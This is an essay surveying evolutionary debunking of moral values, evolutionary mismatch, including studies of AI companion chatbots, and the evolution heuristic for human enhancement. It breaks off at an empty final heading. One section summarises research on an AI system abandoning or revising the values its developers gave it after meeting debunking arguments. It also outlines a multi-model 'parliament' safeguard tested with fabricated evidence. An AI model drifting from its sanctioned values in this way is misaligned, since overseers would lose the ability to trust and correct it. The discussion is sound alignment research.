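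Joyce reached a similar conclusion about morality alone in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). In his view, humans have an inborn tendency to make moral judgements because it helped their ancestors cooperate. Biologists can explain this tendency without supposing that any act in the ancestral environment was really right or wrong, so people have no grounds for believing moral claims, though they might be true. Joyce suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction, talking and acting as if it were true. He can call it useful because he thinks only moral claims are supposed to hold regardless of what people want, so people can still have reasons based on their own desires. Someone who agreed with him could recommend that future people keep their moral habits but could not say they would be wrong to drop them.

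### Replies on behalf of the realist

In 2010, the philosophers David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg separately denied that the realist's values would be right only by luck. Two things can agree without either affecting the other if a third thing explains both. Enoch proposed that survival, or something close to it, is at least somewhat good. If so, selection made people's values roughly match the truth by making them value what helped them survive, even though goodness itself played no part in selection. Wielenberg's third factor is the capacity for thought. If being able to think about rights gives a creature rights, then any creature that believes it has rights is correct, however it came to believe it.

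These replies start by assuming a moral truth, either that survival is good or that thinking creatures have rights. In the same way, Street's intelligent lions could assume that it is good for a male to have as many descendants as possible and conclude that selection had led them to the truth about killing cubs. Enoch and Wielenberg show that realism is consistent with evolution, but someone who doubts that selection gave people the right values will also doubt these assumptions.

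The realist can answer that people must assume something about morality to assess their moral beliefs. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, compares moral belief with perception. People cannot check their senses without using their senses, so a rule against relying on moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs would, if applied to perception, discredit the senses too. And a person who assumed nothing about morality could not tell that selection had led people away from the moral truth, since that requires some idea of what the truth is.

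Street calls it an extraordinary coincidence if evolved values turned out to be true, because people might have had so many different values, such as the view that the colour purple is a reason to scream. Vavova makes the good point that anyone already sure purple is no such reason will count fewer possibilities and find the coincidence less surprising. The comparison with perception is less convincing, because biologists need real cliffs and predators to explain why animals see them. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the claim that selection tracked moral truth, which most realists have abandoned, and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

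### Values that depend on valuers

Street took the dilemma as a reason to reject realism and hold that value depends on creatures that value things, not as a reason to conclude that nothing matters. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. One example she gives of such a view is that something is a reason for a person if their judgement that it is a reason would survive testing against their other values and the facts. On this kind of view, selection helped to give people their starting values, and the truth about value is whatever results when they examine those values carefully. An evolutionary origin therefore does not discredit a value, because there is no independent truth that the value could fail to match. People can still be wrong, however. A man who thinks that he may treat outsiders worse is mistaken if he would give up that judgement after thinking it through.

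Pain seems a difficult case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. She points to patients who, after certain drugs or operations, report the same sensation as before but say it no longer bothers them. If a patient came to enjoy the sensation, it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself was still bad for him. She concludes that pain is bad because of sufferers' attitude towards it.

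Kahane points out that debunking arguments assume an independent truth for beliefs to track, which critics of particular values often overlook. These arguments therefore have no force against someone who thinks that value depends on valuers. That person can accept everything biologists discover about parental love and go on valuing it. Dale and Saad add, however, that learning where a value came from might change what a person endorses. Suppose someone thinks it is always wrong to waste food, but would drop the belief if she knew that it evolved when food was scarce. On this view her belief is mistaken, because it would not survive her knowing the facts.

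On Street's view, an evolutionary origin does not discredit a value, but people could lose that value without making a mistake. She describes a theory on which Ann has reason to want a long life only if she would want one with full information. If Ann's desires changed enough, a long life would no longer be good for her. Similarly, suppose that over several centuries a whole population lost all desire to raise their own children, and would not want it back even if they understood what they had lost. By their own standards they would have made no mistake. People alive today could still try to prevent this, because it matters to them, but they could not say that their descendants had overlooked something.

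### Discrediting some values and sparing others

Some philosophers argue that an evolutionary origin discredits particular values. People tend to think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggested that people recoil from killing at close quarters because their ancestors long faced that kind of violence, whereas killing by pulling a lever is recent. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argued that how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference, so the reaction should carry no weight.

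Singer later applied a similar argument to a problem raised by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it rational to pursue one's own good and also rational to pursue everyone's good equally, but found no way to decide when the two conflicted. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that impartiality should prevail because evolution undermines the justification for partiality but not for impartial benevolence. Selection can explain why people favour themselves and their relatives. They think it cannot explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, since ancestors who did as much for strangers as for their own children would have left fewer descendants.

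Crisp (2025) returns to their argument under the same title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. He also finds egoism the more vulnerable of the two, partly because it depends on assumptions about what makes someone the same person over time.

### One's own children and other people's

Favouring one's own children is the easier case for the critic, because Hamilton's inequality explains it directly. Someone persuaded by de Lazari-Radek and Singer would conclude that a mother's sense that her child matters more than other children is no evidence that it does. They could still favour a future with parental love, since children probably do better with a few devoted adults than with many who care about them no more than about anyone else. But they would be preserving parental love for its effects, and would accept any other arrangement that served children equally well.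 A father who thinks that loving his own daughter is good in itself would regard that arrangement as a loss.

Concern for strangers would then be the value to protect. It is also the more fragile of the two, because many of the societies in the surveys of cooperation applied their moral rules mainly to insiders. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about why people wince at another's pain, sympathy for strangers has an evolutionary explanation, even if the principle of treating everyone equally does not.

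Kahane doubts that impartial benevolence escapes this problem either. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his garden. A visitor tells him that his garden is nothing special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. If counting blades of grass is pointless, following this advice only makes things worse. Similarly, if evolution discredits concern for one's family, extending that concern to everyone does not justify it. A determined egoist could say that people care about others at all only because of an accident of evolution. Impartial benevolence might also have a discreditable origin unrelated to evolution. Nietzsche thought that the morality from which utilitarianism descends began in the resentment of the weak towards the strong.

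Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, also objects that telling people to promote everyone's good equally is no use unless they know what is good for anyone, and that the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by evolution. Animals that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if every theory of well-being has an evolutionary explanation, no theory gains an advantage by lacking one. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great and then learn that they all believe in him because they were brainwashed. They should not simply resume their disagreement. So either the argument discredits the belief that suffering is bad along with favouritism, or that belief has some defence that parents may also be able to use for favouring their own children.

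The best defence of the belief that pain is bad is that people know it from how pain feels, not merely from an inherited opinion. A parent can say something similar about loving a child, but only up to a point. Experience can show a mother how much her son matters to her, but not that he matters more than the boy next door, because she has not felt what that boy's mother feels and so cannot compare. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can therefore keep the claim that pain is bad and still question favouritism. This does not fully establish impartiality, since feeling pain shows a person only that it is bad for them.

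Kahane expects that if debunking arguments work at all, rejecting all evolved values would leave something much stranger than utilitarianism, with perhaps no place for ordinary concern about pain and health. It is therefore unwise to discard only the evolved values one already disliked. Kahane also observes that philosophers' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the views they held beforehand. Debunking arguments can give people who want to preserve parents' favouritism towards their own children reason to be less confident that it is right in itself, but they cannot show that a future without it would be as good.

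### An AI that accepted the argument

In discussing alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the right values, Dale and Saad consider what might happen if a system took these arguments seriously. A developer who wants a system to act on human values has to decide whether to include those that the arguments discredit. The system may also encounter the arguments later and change the values its developers gave it, so successful value learning would not be enough for alignment.

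Hiding the arguments from an AI system would probably fail. Their premises are scattered through biology and philosophy, and a capable system with internet access could reconstruct the arguments from them. It might also notice that the arguments had been removed and infer that they must be good. If developers trained a system without the arguments and then released it, its values could shift when it first encountered them. Training it to accept every such argument would soon lead it to abandon the values they wanted it to have.

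Training an AI system to accept only the good debunking arguments has its own risks. Developers might teach a system that prejudice against other species comes from evolved tribalism and deserves no weight. The system might then apply the lesson to everything that comes from tribalism, including people's belief that their friends and relatives are especially important. It could also seek out arguments for replacing its values with ones that are easier to satisfy. Or it could turn the argument on its own values, because it would know that humans chose them and that humans often influence others' values for reasons unrelated to the truth.

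Dale and Saad conclude that a powerful system should err towards changing its values too little, because a wrong response to debunking arguments could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response would not fix a system that was already dangerous. They also want people to be able to correct the system if it keeps values it should have changed.

They therefore propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, whose members could act only if most or all of them agreed. In their example, developers tune three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, one to reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in absolute duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The developers then show all three copies fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution, and ask them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The members do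 not know that the person is fictional. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of accepting a bad argument, all three would accept it once in a thousand times. Three copies of one model have learned from the same text and may find the same arguments persuasive, which could raise the chance to nearly one in ten. Dale and Saad allow for members built and trained in different ways, and suggest having them reason separately to prevent groupthink and collusion. They present the parliament as an idea for experimenters to test and accept that it suits some settings badly, such as combat or motorway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.

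## Recognising traits that no longer fit their environment

A trait can be worth having and still do harm in the conditions people now live in, so anyone deciding whether to keep it needs to know whether the harm comes from the trait or from its surroundings. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* defines mismatch as a change in the environment that leaves a trait less able, or unable, to produce the effect for which selection favoured it. By that definition, contraception has made sexual desire mismatched, although most people who use it are glad of the result. A mismatch therefore matters to decisions about what to preserve only if it harms people, and not just the spread of their genes.

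1. Name the cue that set the trait off in the ancestral environment, and what the cue signalled.
2. Show that the cue no longer goes with the thing it signalled.
3. Show that people are now worse off for responding to it.
4. Rule out simpler causes of the harm.

### The taste for sugar

*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes the liking for sweetness as a rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it at once. In the ancestral environment, sweetness meant ripe fruit or something equally rich in calories, and anyone who waited might find the fruit gone. Manufacturers can now sweeten almost anything cheaply all year round, even without adding calories. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2005) explains in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* that a sweet taste makes the pancreas release insulin before any sugar reaches the blood, which helps when sugar is on its way. After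 an artificial sweetener, the same reflex lowers blood sugar needlessly.

Buss (2000), in *The Evolution of Happiness*, blames the excess of sugar and animal fat in modern diets for clogged arteries, heart disease and diabetes. The fourth step is harder, because people in rich countries also live longer and move less. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, report that people in subsistence societies get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial ones. The taste for sugar is a good example of mismatch, but it explains only part of the illness that people attribute to it.

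### Claims that are easy to invent

Modern life differs from the ancestral environment in thousands of ways, so a critic can fairly object that any modern misery could be blamed on one of them. Time's *The Evolution of Despair* called severe depression and chronic anxiety "largely diseases of modernity". Its evidence included low levels of a stress hormone in Samoan villagers, an anthropologist who could find no depression among the Kaluli of New Guinea, and the growing share of American households with only one person. But an anthropologist might fail to recognise depression in another culture, and over the decades when more Americans came to live alone, the population also became richer, older and more familiar with psychiatry.

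Nesse (2005), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Mental Health*, thought it uncertain whether mental disorders had become more common at all, because the data needed to tell are missing. He describes an international project that estimated rates of mental disorder from 72,000 interviews in 14 countries. It covered towns and farming villages, and no comparable project has covered hunter-gatherers.

Lea and colleagues set out three tests that a mismatch claim should pass. The condition must be more common or more severe in the new environment than in environments closer to the ancestral one. Researchers must link it to a particular feature of the new environment, after allowing for differences in age, sanitation and medical care. They must also identify the bodily mechanism through which that feature causes the harm.

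Heart disease does well on the first two tests. It is rare in subsistence societies, and people in industrial countries who are about as active as Hadza or Tsimane villagers also have low rates of it. The third test is much harder to pass, at least when researchers look for the genes involved, and Lea and colleagues know of only a handful of clear cases. In one, variants of the gene *APOL1* protect people in Africa against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, but raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans, who are no longer exposed to those parasites. Lea and colleagues recommend studying peoples whose way of life is changing quickly, because researchers can then compare members of the same population who live in old and new ways.

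Some unusual modern behaviour can be explained without evolutionary mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* points out that evolved mechanisms produce different behaviour in different circumstances, so a custom found only in modern cities may come from a mechanism adjusting normally to city life.

### AI companions

People who talk to a chatbot for company are responding to a cue that, until very recently, only another person could give. Among hunter-gatherers, someone who listened, remembered your troubles and confided in you had spent time on you instead of on someone else, and was more likely than a stranger to feed you when you were ill. A chatbot can supply the attention without the help. Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, count the wish to belong among several evolved motives that AI may either serve or frustrate.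 The first two steps of the diagnosis are therefore easy, but the third needs evidence that people are worse off.

The best evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal calculations of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about government policy.

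After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. Yet people who talked to the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the difference grew. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference between the two groups in anxiety, depression, loneliness or social connection. Participants who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

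Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. By their classification, 68 per cent of participants came to want the AI more and 41 per cent to like it less. If the two changes had been unrelated, about 28 per cent would have shown both, so the 23 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

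Other trials also found little benefit or harm on average. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, with people assigned to play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial of this kind with 183 people. It found no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

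Results for heavy users look worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week experiment with 981 people, found that those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier and saw less of other people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the users in both studies chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may choose to use it more. The second study allowed for well-being at the start, but it measured chatbot use, time with people and final well-being all in the second survey, so it cannot show which came first.

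So far, the evidence that AI companionship is pointless for the average user is stronger than the evidence that it is harmful. However, a month is a short time, and a minority of users may come to depend on it, which an average would not show.

### The smoke-detector principle

A mechanism can go off wrongly most of the time without being mismatched, or faulty in any way. People put up with a smoke detector that responds to burnt toast because one that never did so might also miss a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to panic. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Let *p* be the probability that it is one, *R* the cost of running away, and *H* the harm if there is a lion and the animal stays. Running costs *R* whether or not the lion is there. Staying costs *pH* on average. If running always works, the animal does better to run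 whenever *pH* > *R*, or

*p* > *R*/*H*.

In Nesse's example, running uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Suppose it hears a hundred noises that each have a 2 per cent chance of being a lion. Running from all of them uses 10,000 calories, while ignoring them all leads to two attacks on average, equivalent to losing 20,000. Running every time is therefore better, even though about 98 of the runs are unnecessary. If running prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double to 2 per cent.

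The share of alarms that are false depends on how common real dangers are and how well an animal can tell them from harmless noise, as well as on the threshold. In a 2005 paper, Nesse modelled an animal whose evidence of danger overlaps with such noise. When a missed danger does ten times as much harm as an alarm, and half of all cues come from real dangers, 37 per cent of alarms are false. If a missed danger does a thousand times as much harm, the figure is 50 per cent. If, in addition, only one cue in ten comes from a real danger, it rises to 89 per cent, and much sharper hearing would reduce it only to 65. These figures are illustrative, as Nesse looked for real measurements of how far signs of danger overlap with harmless ones in animals' defences and found none.

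Even 89 useless alarms in a hundred would not show that fear no longer fits its environment, because the model would give the same result for an impala on the savannah, where fear fits well. Showing mismatch requires evidence that the probabilities or costs have changed. They clearly have for snakes: Nesse (2022), in *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, recalls that most of his patients with snake phobias had never met a snake in the wild. He thinks mismatch does more to explain deficient fear than excessive fear. People are far too little afraid of guns, dirty needles and fast driving, which are too new for selection to have prepared anyone to fear them.

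### Anxiety and low mood

The principle implies that a person can have useless anxiety without having anything wrong with them. Nesse worked in an anxiety clinic for years before he began telling patients that panic was a normal response to extreme danger and that their attacks were false alarms. He found that they better understood their urge to flee and were more willing to complete treatment. That is one doctor's experience, not a trial, but the explanation at least spares people the belief that their brains are defective.

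Even if the capacity for anxiety is an adaptation, anxiety disorders need not be, and Nesse insists that they are not. Repeated encounters with predators are good evidence that a place is dangerous, so a fear system that becomes more sensitive after each scare is useful. In panic disorder, the attacks themselves make the system more sensitive. A patient who mistakes a racing heart for a heart attack starts to watch for it, notices it more often, and becomes frightened by a symptom of fear. The original mechanism may be sound, but this cycle can leave someone unable to go out.

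*The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* reports that Nesse and his colleagues thought the same principle might apply to depression. The argument is weaker there, because it depends on false alarms doing little harm. A panic attack is over in minutes, while an episode of depression can last for months, during which a person may lose a job or a marriage. If a false alarm does half as much harm as the danger it guards against, the alarm should go off only when that danger is at least 50 per cent likely, so most alarms ought to be justified. The principle may explain why people feel low for a day or two after a setback that turns out not to matter, but it is a poor explanation of a depression that lasts half a year.

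The calculation also includes only effects on reproduction. Someone who lives with the fear can reasonably include the distress as well. Suppose they find an episode of panic as bad as losing another 900 calories. Each alarm is then as bad as losing 1,000 calories, and the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. So a person could be right to want a less sensitive fear response even while accepting that theirs is set exactly as selection favoured.

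### Why people are not built to be content

Buss gives three reasons why selection did not make people happy, one of which is the mismatch between modern and ancestral environments. He cites experiments in which men who had looked at pictures of attractive women felt less committed to their partners afterwards, as did women who had seen images of dominant, high-status men. Our ancestors had no photographs and may have had only a dozen or two possible partners to choose from.

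His second reason is that some mechanisms, such as jealousy, anger and anxiety, make people act by being unpleasant. *Well-Being, Self-Actualization, and Fundamental Motives* argues that dissatisfaction served purposes as important as satisfaction did. The third reason is competition. Only one of two women who want the same husband can marry him, and people have evolved to envy those above them and to enjoy seeing them fall. Better surroundings may remedy mismatch, but no environment could give everybody higher status than everybody else.

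Buss adds that people quickly get used to what they gain. An ancestor who stayed satisfied for life after one good hunt would have stopped hunting. Americans in the 1990s had more cars and televisions than a few decades earlier but were no happier. Losing a hundred dollars also upsets people more than winning a hundred pleases them. Some sources of happiness do not fade in this way. Buss reports that married people are happier than single people even after allowing for age and income, though happier people may also be more likely to marry.

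Glenn Geher and Nicole Wedberg later proposed a "positive evolutionary psychology", which would use findings like these to help people live better, for instance by identifying and correcting mismatches in schools, politics and technology. In his foreword to their book, adapted in Scientific American as *Toward a Positive Evolutionary Psychology*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman complains that evolutionary psychologists have dwelt on conflict, infidelity and violence and neglected love and creativity, which people also evolved to be capable of. As evidence that the approach can work, he cites a treatment for depression that prescribes exercise, sunlight, sleep, company and a better diet, after which at least half of patients improve. Some of them might have improved anyway, and because the treatment changes five things at once, it cannot show which of the five patients had been missing.

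Kaufman cautions that what felt good to our ancestors is not always good for us, and that some people choose meaningful work over a more pleasant life even though the work makes them anxious. He also warns that an apparent mismatch between modern society and the human species may be a mismatch between one person and the society they live in. A shy child who hates a noisy school may need a different school, even if most children are happy there.

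### Changing the surroundings, the person or neither

Mismatch is a relation between a trait and its surroundings, so a diagnosis does not tell anyone which of the two to change.

Buss mostly recommends changing the surroundings. People can live nearer their relatives, or at least telephone them, and can choose partners who resemble them, which he says lowers the risk of infidelity and so of jealousy. He also discusses Tooby and Cosmides's idea that modern people feel lonely among friendly acquaintances partly because, without famines and raids, they seldom find out who would help them in serious trouble. Buss suggests small tests of friendship instead. Designers could make a similar change to AI companions. Kirk and colleagues found that people warmed to the less affectionate versions over the month, but companies usually train models on reactions to single conversations, in which the affectionate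 ones seem best.

Changing the surroundings leaves the trait intact for when people need it, and they can reverse the change if it was a mistake. But many of these surroundings exist because people like them. A company that sells a less sweet drink may lose customers to a competitor with a sweeter one, and a person who moves back to their home village may have to give up their job.

Changing the person makes more sense when the surroundings are harmless. If a man fears snakes but lives in a city and has never seen one, he can be treated by staying close to a snake until his fear begins to subside. This can take an hour or more, and the phobia usually goes. Antidepressants can block panic attacks, and Nesse says that some months without attacks may leave patients less sensitive after they stop the drug. These treatments adjust a mechanism without removing it. David Pearce's proposal to abolish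 suffering through biotechnology would require removing one, which is the kind of change Bostrom and Sandberg's evolution heuristic is meant to test.

Leaving the trait alone is often right when its false alarms do people little harm, or when it reduces only their inclusive fitness. Couples who use contraception have no reason to want their desire for sex to serve its evolved function again. Leaving the trait alone is also the safest choice while a claim of mismatch is supported only by a plausible story. But the smoke-detector principle does not justify refusing treatment, because if most alarms are false, doctors can safely block most of them. This is why people can usually take painkillers and cough medicine without harm. Blocking the few real alarms is dangerous. Patients who take codeine for a cough after surgery can develop pneumonia, and people born unable to feel pain tend to die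 in early adulthood.

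## Deciding whether a trait can be altered without loss

Before people alter a trait permanently, they need to estimate what else would change with it. For mental traits, they usually have to do this without knowing how the brain produces the trait. A patient who develops pneumonia while taking codeine, a cough suppressant, can stop taking it, but someone whose genes were altered before birth cannot easily undo the change and may pass it on to their children.

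The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed a rule of thumb for such cases, the evolution heuristic, in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), which they wrote with van der Merwe, revised the heuristic. It applies to enhancements, which they define as changes that improve some part of a person beyond its normal healthy range or add a new ability. An enhancement in this sense can be useless, as stronger sweat glands would be to most people.

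### Why has evolution not already done it?

If a change would benefit people, it is surprising that natural selection has not already made it. Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a great engineer whose work amateurs can seldom improve. They find the comparison useful because it fails in particular places, where amateurs have a chance of making improvements.

1. Describe the trait that the change would produce, apart from the drug or gene that would produce it.
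2. Ask why people have not already evolved that trait, if it is a good one to have.
3. Look for an answer in trade-offs that have changed since ancestral times, in differences between what spreads genes and what people value, or in limits on what selection could build.
4. Work out what the change will cost if that answer is right, and decide whether the cost is acceptable.

Trade-offs have changed most obviously for food. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or 60 per cent in newborn babies. Ancestors who were often hungry could not spare the energy for a more active brain, but people with plenty of food probably can. A drug that gave them more mental energy but made them burn more calories would therefore pass the test. Drugs that let people sleep less are harder to judge. Sleep saves energy, but it also has functions that biologists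 poorly understand, and nobody can tell whether a trade-off has changed without knowing what it was. Bostrom and Sandberg are therefore more cautious about stimulants such as modafinil.

Contraception is the clearest case of a change that people want and selection would not favour. A pill that improved memory is harder to judge. If no changed trade-off or limit on selection explains why people don't already have better memories, then a better memory probably reduced inclusive fitness somehow. People should find out how before they decide that they don't mind the effect. When geneticists engineered mice with better memories, the mice were also more sensitive to pain.

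Selection may also be unable to reach an arrangement that people could. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia, which can be fatal. Suppose people with no copy leave a fraction *s* fewer surviving children than people with one copy, and people with two copies leave a fraction *t* fewer. The gene then settles at a frequency of *s*/(*s* + *t*). If *s* is 0.1 and *t* is 0.9, the frequency is one in ten, so 1 per cent of children have anaemia, 18 per cent have protection and 81 per cent have neither. It would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. Parents could achieve that by screening, but selection cannot maintain it, because a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies.

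Limits on selection adequately explain why a trait never evolved only if they rule out every way of producing it. No animal could have evolved a titanium skeleton, for example. But if a drug works by imitating a substance the body already makes, selection could have made the body produce more of it, so we still need to explain why that did not happen.

If there is a convincing explanation for why natural selection would not have made a beneficial change, Bostrom and colleagues see no special reason to fear it, although it may still have ordinary side effects. If nobody can think of a plausible explanation, they advise great caution, though long experience with a treatment or good animal experiments can outweigh this concern. They warn most strongly against a change when people understand the trait and none of the possible explanations applies, because they then expect the change to fail or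 do harm.

A trait often has several competing explanations, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend weighing them by their probabilities. Suppose a change would do 10 units of good if one explanation is right and 30 units of harm if the other is. The change is worth making only if the first explanation is more than 75 per cent likely. Few claims about the evolved function of a human mental trait are that well supported.

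### Children who cannot feel pain

Pain is a good test of the heuristic because most people would like less of it and a few people have almost none. Selection could have removed pain, since a fault in a single gene can do so. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* explains that the gene *SCN9A* builds a channel in sensory nerves that amplifies small electrical changes. Without this channel, the nerves cannot send pain signals. People still want the undamaged bodies their ancestors needed. Unless modern medicine has changed the trade-off, none of the heuristic's answers to why evolution kept pain would justify removing it.

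Children who cannot feel pain show what would be lost without it. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. She also bit her tongue until it ulcerated and scraped her feet raw while learning to walk. At four she broke a bone in her foot, but doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and did not X-ray it for weeks. By five she had learned from adults not to bite her fingers. Her intelligence and sweating were normal, and she seemed able to sense temperature, so the lack of pain is the most likely cause of her injuries.

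*A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* reports that repeated fractures, burns and bites help to shorten the lives of children born unable to feel pain. Some of these children also have other problems. Amin, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis With Orthopedic and Self‐Injury Complications*, describe a five-year-old boy with a broken thigh bone who could neither feel pain nor sweat, and who had recurrent fevers. An early death in a child like him might have little to do with the absence of pain. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in the case report *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, write that careful medical attention can lengthen these patients' lives. Medicine has therefore made the inability to feel pain somewhat less dangerous, though these children still need constant watching.

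### Jo Cameron

The Independent identifies Jo Cameron as the Scottish woman whose unusual genes researchers at University College London have studied since her sixties. At 66 she had an operation on the base of her thumb that patients usually find very painful afterwards. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* that she rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day, and took no painkiller except paracetamol after the operation. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced one of her hips, which had severe arthritis that she had not felt. She had also broken a wrist and been cut and burned without pain, and often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed the injury.

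She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She told the researchers that she never panicked, and that for years she had lost words mid-sentence and forgotten where she had put her keys. The Week's *Gene mutation means Scottish woman feels no pain* describes how a van forced her car off the road and it overturned in a ditch. After freeing herself, she comforted the van's young driver, who was shaking.

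Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic features that affect FAAH, the enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One feature is a common variant that weakens the enzyme. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA just beyond the enzyme's gene, in a stretch the researchers named *FAAH-OUT*. Compared with four other people, she had 70 per cent more anandamide in her blood and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son, who inherited only the deletion, is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter do not have the deletion and feel pain normally.

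Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, made a similar deletion in human kidney cells, and the activity of the *FAAH* gene fell by about half. In Cameron's skin cells, they found 797 genes at least twice as active as in those of four other women, and 348 no more than half as active. One patient's cells can differ from other people's for many reasons, so the deletion need not have caused all these differences. Her skin cells also closed a gap in a dish faster than the others did, which fits what she had noticed about her healing. One of the researchers said on Science Friday's *woman who feels no pain* that her wounds heal 20 to 30 per cent faster than other people's.

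Cameron was a fit, cheerful woman with two grown-up children and no illness except arthritis, so reducing pain and anxiety does not always ruin a life. Her case is weaker evidence that such a change would be safe for others. The researchers found her because she had lived long enough to need operations on her hip and thumb. They would probably never have heard of someone with the same genes who died at 20 of an appendicitis they couldn't feel. If her hip had hurt, she might also have had treatment sooner. And she has had antibiotics and surgeons all her life, while an ancestor who didn't notice burns would have had neither.

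Attempts to imitate her condition with drugs have also gone badly. Pharmaceutical companies have spent some twenty years developing drugs that block the FAAH enzyme, and none has reached patients outside trials. One of them caused fatal brain damage in a trial, which researchers later attributed to its effects on targets other than FAAH. The heuristic could not have predicted this, because it tests only whether people should want a trait, and a drug meant to produce a desirable trait can still be poisonous.

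### Is the human design worth trusting?

Glover's *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984) had already criticised the belief that every genetic gain brings a matching loss, which is a stronger belief than Bostrom and Sandberg's. He pointed out that some natural mutations bring benefits without such a loss, so artificial ones might too. Losses also depend on circumstances. Removing the sickle-cell gene takes away protection against malaria, but this matters only where there is malaria. A change that reduces reproduction also need not be a loss to the people who have it. A gene that made its bearers musical prodigies but sterile would soon disappear, but the prodigies might be delighted with it.

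Buchanan and the philosopher Russell Powell argued in *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011) that leaving human genes alone is not safe either. Selection has done little about diseases of old age, because they strike after most people have finished having children. It can spread a useful gene only if those who lack it leave fewer descendants, often because they die young. It also doesn't protect species from extinction, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. Deliberate genetic change could give everyone resistance to a new disease without the disease first killing those who lacked it. Powell and Buchanan also doubted that human traits are so connected that changing one must disturb the others, because many parts of the body develop fairly independently and some have backups.

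Bostrom and colleagues reply that they do not assume the human design is the best possible, since they use the heuristic to look for ways in which it falls short. If people overrate evolution, they say, the heuristic will raise more false alarms, and a change that still passes will deserve more confidence. That is a fair reply, but if a false alarm led people to reject a safe gene that prevents Alzheimer's disease, many would become ill unnecessarily.

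The heuristic can also make a change look safer than it is. It requires a plausible account of why selection did not make the change, and a just-so story can provide one. A company selling a concentration drug could claim that distractible ancestors were better at noticing lions, and the drug would seem to pass. This explanation might be right, and Bostrom and Sandberg suggest something similar, but until it is tested it offers little reassurance about the drug's effects on the brain.

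Glover recommended altering genes only when there is strong reason to think that the risk of disaster is very small and that the benefit justifies it. He was particularly worried about mistakes that the altered people would defend. Parents might aim for imaginative children and produce a generation that was also violent, liked being that way, and fought anyone who tried to correct it. Cameron has at least lived with her mutations for decades, but nobody has tried out a wholly new kind of mind.

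### Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering

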